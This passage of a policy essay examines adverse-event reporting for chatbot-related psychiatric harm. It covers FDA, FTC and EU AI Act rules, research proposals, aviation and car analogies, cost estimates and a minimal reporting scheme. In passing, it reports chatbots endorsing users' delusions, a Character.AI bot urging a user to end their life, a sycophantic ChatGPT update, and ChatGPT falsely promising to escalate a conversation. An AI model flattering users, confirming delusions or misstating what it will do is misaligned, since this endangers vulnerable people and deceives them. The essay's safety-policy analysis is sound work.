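The FDA's rules would cover the man's case much better if his chatbot were a medical device. A device maker must report within 30 calendar days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Poor design and user error both count as ways a device can contribute.

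Unlike the drug rules, the device rules do not automatically count a hospital stay as a "serious injury". The injury must be life-threatening, cause permanent impairment or damage, or need medical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage. A company could argue that a man who recovers after 12 days had no such injury. His doctors might answer that he needed treatment to prevent lasting damage. Even if his injury did not qualify, the company might have to report a malfunction if the chatbot had repeatedly endorsed his delusions and could do so again.

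This is mostly theoretical for now, because the FDA had authorised no generative AI devices by September 2026 and the man's chatbot is a general assistant. A company that marketed a chatbot as a treatment for depression without authorisation would still be selling a device, and it could face legal action for the unauthorised sale as well as for failing to report injuries.

The FDA has begun to consider what rules generative AI devices for mental health would need. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed these devices in November 2025. The FDA gave the panel hypothetical examples, including a prescription chatbot that provides talk therapy to adults with depression.

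Worst Pills, Best Pills' *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked for at least two well-designed randomised trials of each chatbot's safety and effectiveness before it is sold. Trials of the usual size would still miss rare harms, so the FDA would also need good reports of harm after release.

The panel can only advise the FDA, and its meeting did not create any new duty to report.

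### The FTC and Congress

The FTC's orders of September 2025 were a one-off request for information. They did not require the seven companies to report new injuries as they happened.

The public will see the answers only if the FTC decides to publish findings, which can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029. Even without publishing a report, the FTC can use what it learns to open an investigation of a particular company.

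No federal law requires the makers of general-purpose or companion chatbots to report users' psychiatric injuries. Of two prominent Senate bills from 2025, the GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors, and the AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue the developers of defective AI systems. A ban could prevent some injuries, and lawsuits could compensate some families, but neither would give a regulator regular reports of cases to check for patterns.

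### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has two separate duties to report a "serious incident". The definition includes a death or serious harm to health, even if the AI led to it only indirectly. Unlike the California and New York definitions, it can cover an injury to one person.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" AI systems must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The Act's high-risk list consists mainly of uses such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing. It does not include chatting with adults for company, so this duty would usually not cover ChatGPT or Replika. AI in medical devices can also be high-risk, but device makers report most injuries under the EU's existing device rules.

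The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The other duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 calculations to train. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and it almost certainly covers the main models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their developers have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them if they don't since August 2026.

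The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It gives them 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health, explicitly including mental health. They must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's basic duty to report still applies to any of its models that are large enough.

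If the man lived in Munich, the company might have to report his case. Twelve days on a psychiatric ward would probably count as serious harm to his health, but it is less clear whether the chatbot caused it. The code's deadlines apply when a developer establishes, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. The sister's letter and the attached conversations could be enough for that, especially if the chatbot had endorsed his fears for weeks. But the company makes the first judgement, and it could decide not to report on the ground that he was already becoming ill, which a drug maker could not do.

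The code also encourages developers to look for incidents in news stories, social media posts and incident databases, and to help users report them. This advice goes further than the international drug standard. If developers follow it, they should find incidents whose victims never contacted them.

The AI Office does not have to publish the reports it receives, so the sister might never learn whether the company had sent one. Her letter might also go to the wrong company if her brother had used a companion app that runs on another firm's model. The duty to report would then fall on the model's developer, which would know about his illness only if she or the app's maker told it.

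## Would medicine-style reporting work for chatbots?

Several groups of researchers have proposed a reporting system for chatbots modelled on those used for drug safety. It would probably work well when a single reply is dangerous in itself, because the company can look up what its chatbot wrote. It would work less well for delusions and suicidal thoughts that build up over weeks, because establishing the cause would take other evidence.

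### The proposals

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of academics for advice on regulating the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favoured a system in which developers must report adverse events and users can choose to. It proposed starting with a short, precise list of harms, because some schemes in other fields defined reportable events so broadly that trivial reports risked hiding important ones. The agency in charge could widen the list later and would pass reports to whichever existing regulator had the relevant expertise.

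They raise the possibility of exempting a developer from mandatory reporting if it tests its model well enough before release and publishes a summary. This would weaken the system, because reporting is meant to catch what tests miss. The generative version of Woebot passed its tests with invented users and still gave bad replies to real ones.

Dohnány and colleagues propose building on the UK's Yellow Card scheme with a central platform where users, teachers and therapists could report new dangers. They argue that no company can test a chatbot on everything people might say to it, so some faults will appear only after release. Three of the nine researchers work at Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, so the idea has some support inside the industry.

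Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting Yellow Card itself. They point out that doctors see the patient but not how the chatbot works, while companies have the conversations but lack clinical training. Regulators have the power to act but hear about too few cases. In a December 2025 letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, for example, state attorneys general used conversations that parents had made public to warn chatbot companies about harm to children. Au Yeung and colleagues also want doctors to ask new psychiatric patients which chatbots they use, whether they use them at night and whether they would share a transcript.

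Extending Yellow Card to chatbots may be a smaller step than it sounds. The scheme already accepts reports about software and AI that count as medical devices, and about e-cigarettes, most of which are ordinary consumer products. But extending it would not by itself oblige chatbot companies to pass on what their users tell them.

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) calls for a public register open to health professionals, users and families. The psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon, who worked on Chung and colleagues' study of press reports, also wants systematic monitoring. In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, he compares the present situation to the thalidomide disaster, when reports of birth defects came before formal studies. But suicidal thoughts are too common for a few cases to stand out, as thalidomide's rare limb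 defects did.

*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the most detailed timetable. It proposes regulating health chatbots according to what they can do, even if their makers sell them as wellness tools. Nobody has tried this approach in practice, and the paper illustrates it with an imaginary mental-health chatbot that has more than a million users aged 13 to 25. After a critical event, the company would suspend the feature responsible within 24 hours if technically feasible, and notify the regulator within 72 hours where the law required it. An independent board would then look for the cause.

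Researchers also need a way to report flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. Many companies' terms of use forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing their account. Bommasani and colleagues discuss giving these researchers legal protection like that given to people who test computer security. They also want a way to send each finding to every company it affects, because a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for such reports in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

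That form would suit the psychiatrist who tested chatbots by posing as a desperate 14-year-old. A register should accept reports of such tests and count them separately from reports of injuries.

### One email as a case report

In March 2025, a Character.AI user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had urged them to end their life. The table shows how a drug safety officer might record the email.

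| Field | What the public record shows | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | A user, not named | The company, from the account |
| Age | Not given, though the chatbot called the user a "kid" | The company, from the declared age, or the user |
| Reporter | Apparently the same user | The company, from the email |
| Product | Character.AI; the character is not named | The company, from the chat log |
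| Model version | Unknown | The company, from its release records |
| What the chatbot wrote | Hostile replies, as the user recorded them | The company, from the chat log |
| Earlier messages | Unknown | The company, from the chat log |
| What happened to the user | Unknown | The user, a relative or a doctor |
| Other possible causes | Unknown, though the chatbot mentioned a mental illness | The user or a doctor |
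| The company's response | No reply is public | The company, from help-centre records |

A drug report needs a patient, a reporter, a product and an adverse event. The email seems to identify the first three, but it describes what the chatbot wrote, not what happened to the user. Under drug rules, the company would have to ask the user what happened. If the user never answered, the company might not have a valid case, even though its chatbot had told someone to die. The rules for medical devices fit better because they also cover a malfunction that could kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again.

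The company could probably have filled most of the gaps within an hour if it still had the conversation. To fill the rest, it needed to contact the user, first to check that they were safe and offer crisis support, then to ask about their age and any injury or treatment. A drug company can often ask the patient's doctor instead, but a chatbot company rarely knows who the user's doctor is.

The exact date of the email is not public, but suppose it arrived on 10 March. Under Liu and Liu's timetable, the company would have suspended the character by 11 March and told a regulator by 13 March. A drug maker would have had until 25 March to report an unexpected reaction that put a patient in hospital, and a device maker would usually have had until 9 April to report a dangerous malfunction.

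Character.AI had no such deadline, and the email became public 19 months later only because Kentucky had sued. If a regulator had received a copy in 2025, the record would not depend on the files of a company that is now bankrupt.

### What makes chatbots harder to monitor

A medicine usually has the same active ingredient it had under that name ten years ago, but a chatbot can change overnight and keep its name, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI rewrote its standing instructions in April 2025. A report that mentions only "ChatGPT" therefore doesn't identify which version the person used. Even two people using the same version can get different replies because of chance, their settings or what the chatbot remembers about them.

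Drug regulators have a milder form of this problem with biological medicines, which can vary between batches, so European regulators ask for the brand and batch number in each report. A chatbot company could automatically attach the model version, standing instructions and memory settings to each report, since users rarely know them. Liu and Liu also want companies to log what changes in each release, so that investigators can match a rise in reports to an update.

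Chatbots also have no prescribed dose. Suppose a man sends a chatbot 20 messages a day in his first week and 400 a day in his third, by which time he is delusional. The heavier use may have made him ill, or he may have sent more messages because he was ill, since mania makes people talk more. A company could learn more by setting a daily limit for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups. Microsoft limited everyone's conversations with Bing at the same time, so it had no comparison group.

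People in distress seek out chatbots, so some users will have a crisis whatever the chatbot writes. This makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot contributed to a particular crisis. The same difficulty with antidepressants helps explain why the FDA's boxed warning came 14 years after the first prominent case reports.

Someone whose chatbot has confirmed a delusion may not notice the harm. Relatives and doctors therefore need a way to report it, even though they often have not seen the conversation. Their reports would still miss people who live alone and have no doctor, who may be among those at greatest risk.

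### What makes them easier

A chatbot leaves an exact record of what it wrote, which has no equivalent for drugs. An investigator can check the words first and then consider whether they injured anyone. Au Yeung and colleagues compare secure conversation logs to an aircraft's flight recorder. But users can delete chats, and some people run downloaded models on their own computers, where no company has a log.

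Companies also know how many people use their products. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate this from outside when they studied American users' conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that the number of conversations in which people sought support with these thoughts rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which a chatbot encouraged the thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about 33%. Without the total, the second increase would suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous.

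The totals are probably far too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took ChatGPT's failure rate on deliberately difficult conversations and applied it to ordinary ones, including those with other companies' chatbots. The improvement is also uncertain, since their model gives only a 59% probability that use rose while the risk per conversation fell. News reports could not have settled the question either. After removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers found one individual case in the OECD's incident monitor for 2024 and three for 2025, one of which probably involved two deaths. The companies could replace most of these guesses with their own figures.

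A company can also compare versions directly. Suppose it gives an update to 10 million users, chosen at random, while another 10 million keep the old version. Over the next month, 1,000 people in the old group have a severe crisis, compared with 1,200 in the new group. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But if only 2% of these people report what happened, the company receives 20 reports from the old group and 24 from the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

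Scanning both groups' conversations with a classifier might reveal the difference. The classifier would make mistakes, but probably similar ones in both groups. It would also miss harms the company hadn't thought to look for, which reports can reveal.

Finally, a chatbot fix can reach everyone at once. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic update in about a day, whereas a recalled tablet may sit in a bathroom cabinet for years. But a bad fix reaches everyone just as quickly, as Replika's users discovered, so a reporting form should also accept complaints about fixes. Liu and Liu suggest matching the response to the problem, from ending one conversation to disabling a feature or suspending the whole app. They warn against locking users out without another source of crisis support.

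### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Chatbot companies have no routine way to warn each other about dangers they discover. Neither did airlines in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

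The United States responded with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

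The aviation reporting system works partly because pilots gain something by reporting. A chatbot company that reports a suicide may gain nothing and be sued, so confidentiality alone would probably not persuade it to report. The company's staff are more comparable to pilots. A confidential channel outside the company could have helped OpenAI employees who thought the April 2025 update flattered users too much, because they had seen a near miss before most users saw the product.

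Car safety reporting is closer to what chatbots need. Anyone can send a complaint to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes it without the person's name. Since a scandal over failing tyres in 2000, larger manufacturers have also had to send the agency regular figures on deaths, injuries and complaints. Small manufacturers report much less, mainly claims about deaths.

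A chatbot regulator would need people with the time and expertise to recognise a pattern, as well as the complaints themselves. In 2007, NHTSA staff considered investigating airbags that had failed to open in some General Motors cars, but the agency decided the evidence did not justify an investigation. General Motors recalled the cars in 2014 because of a faulty ignition switch, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

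NHTSA's crash-reporting rule also avoids arguments about cause. Since 2021, it has required companies to report certain serious crashes if driver-assistance or self-driving software was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, whether or not the software was at fault. A chatbot rule could similarly require a report if the person had used the chatbot in the weeks before the event.

### Objections

A simple form would attract many weak reports, including jokes, complaints about refunds and reports written by other chatbots. But the FDA already handles millions of drug reports by prioritizing the serious ones. A chatbot company has an advantage over the FDA because it can often check a report against the conversation. It should not discard a relative's report just because it cannot find the chat, since the user may have deleted it.

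A regulator rarely needs the whole conversation, so the company could protect the user's privacy by sending only their age group, the chatbot's version, the harmful replies and what happened afterwards. It could keep the rest in case an investigator needs it. Liu and Liu suggest that companies encrypt sensitive health conversations, store them briefly and delete them automatically unless someone reports a possible adverse event. They designed this approach for health chatbots and warn that extending it to general-purpose chatbots could mean scanning everyone's messages for health information. User reports avoid much of that problem because the company knows which conversation to look at.

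A relative's report is harder to handle. The sister in the invented case has good reason to write, but her brother may not want anyone to read his messages. The company could accept her account and preserve the conversation without showing it to her, then ask him for permission to use it, except in emergencies.

A company may fear that each report will be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit. Drug makers' reports do not count as admissions, and chatbot companies' reports should have the same protection. That protection should not give companies immunity for what they did before or after the report. The duty to report should begin when anyone at the company receives the complaint, so that a company cannot avoid it by leaving its help-centre email unread.

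Bommasani and colleagues also note that a disclosure rule could conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. They say American courts are more likely to uphold such a rule if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is modest. A rule requiring companies to disclose a count of reported hospital stays should therefore be easier to defend than one requiring them to state that a chatbot is dangerous.

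Strict rules could favour large companies that already have lawyers and safety staff. But a company with few employees can have millions of users, so Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on ordinary measures such as staff numbers. The number of users is a better test, although someone has to define how to count them. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) puts Character.AI's monthly users at more than 20 million, while Mengesha and colleagues cite 45 million for 2025. If the threshold fell between those numbers, whether the rules covered the company would depend on which count was used.

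**Mistaking distress for injury.** Many reports will be about people who were already ill, some of whom will have been better off with the chatbot than without it. Publishing the raw totals could frighten people away from something that helps them. It could also push companies to make their chatbots refuse any conversation about suicide, which might leave a lonely person with nobody to talk to. This is the most serious objection, because regulators still do not know whether the antidepressant warning did more good than harm.

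The regulator can reduce this risk by publishing the number of users alongside the reports and stating that a report does not prove the chatbot caused the harm. It should also avoid ordering a major change based on reports alone, unless the chatbot's replies are plainly dangerous, such as telling people to kill themselves.

### The smallest scheme that could work

A workable scheme could begin with a short list of reportable events: deaths, suicide attempts, self-harm that needs treatment, and emergency or hospital care for a psychiatric crisis. The list should also include chatbot replies that encourage suicide, serious violence or stopping essential medication, even if nobody was hurt. Gradual dependence on a chatbot would not qualify at first unless it led to one of these events. This would leave a real gap, but dependence is hard to define, and the regulator could add it once reviewers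 could apply a definition consistently.

Users, relatives and doctors would report harms through the app or a public website and receive a reference number. The chatbot could offer a reporting form when a user describes a serious harm, instead of falsely promising to escalate the conversation, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks.

The company would immediately save the conversation and the details of the chatbot version, and a trained person would read the report within one working day. Within 15 days the company would send a case report to the regulator, without having to decide whether the chatbot was to blame. Every three months it would publish the number of reports, the number of users in each age group and the dates of major updates. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users would report only deaths and the most dangerous replies.

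If reports clustered around one product or update, the regulator could order the company to compare versions and let an outside expert check the result. Without this power, the regulator might collect warnings for years and never find out which ones were right.

In Britain, the MHRA could run the scheme through Yellow Card, though imposing duties on companies would require a new law. In the United States, the FDA knows how to assess such reports but has no authority over most chatbots, while the FTC can act against unfair and deceptive products but is not a health agency. Congress could ask the FDA to collect the reports and the FTC to enforce the rules.

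Nobody has published a good estimate of the cost of such reporting. Liu and Liu found no validated figures for audits and certification, but they count basic adverse event reporting among the cheaper safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory reporting of cyberattacks to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would cost government and industry billions of dollars over ten years. When CISA proposed its rule in 2024, it estimated the government's share at about $1.2 billion for some 210,000 reports, or roughly $5,700 each.

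Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots had 243 million weekly users in the United States in December 2025. As a rough calculation, if one user in 20,000 were the subject of a qualifying report each year, the regulator would receive about 12,000 reports. At CISA's cost per report, that would be about $68 million a year, or 28 cents per user. A leaner office with 40 staff at $200,000 each and $4 million for software would cost $12 million, or about 5 cents per user. The companies' own reviewers might add $7 million if each report took five hours at $120 an hour.

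Liu and Liu suggest that a levy on the industry could pay for independent oversight, provided a neutral body controlled the money. The number of people who would report is the least certain figure in this calculation. If it were ten times higher, the regulator would spend nearly $700 million a year at CISA's rate, which is a good reason to start with a short list of serious events.
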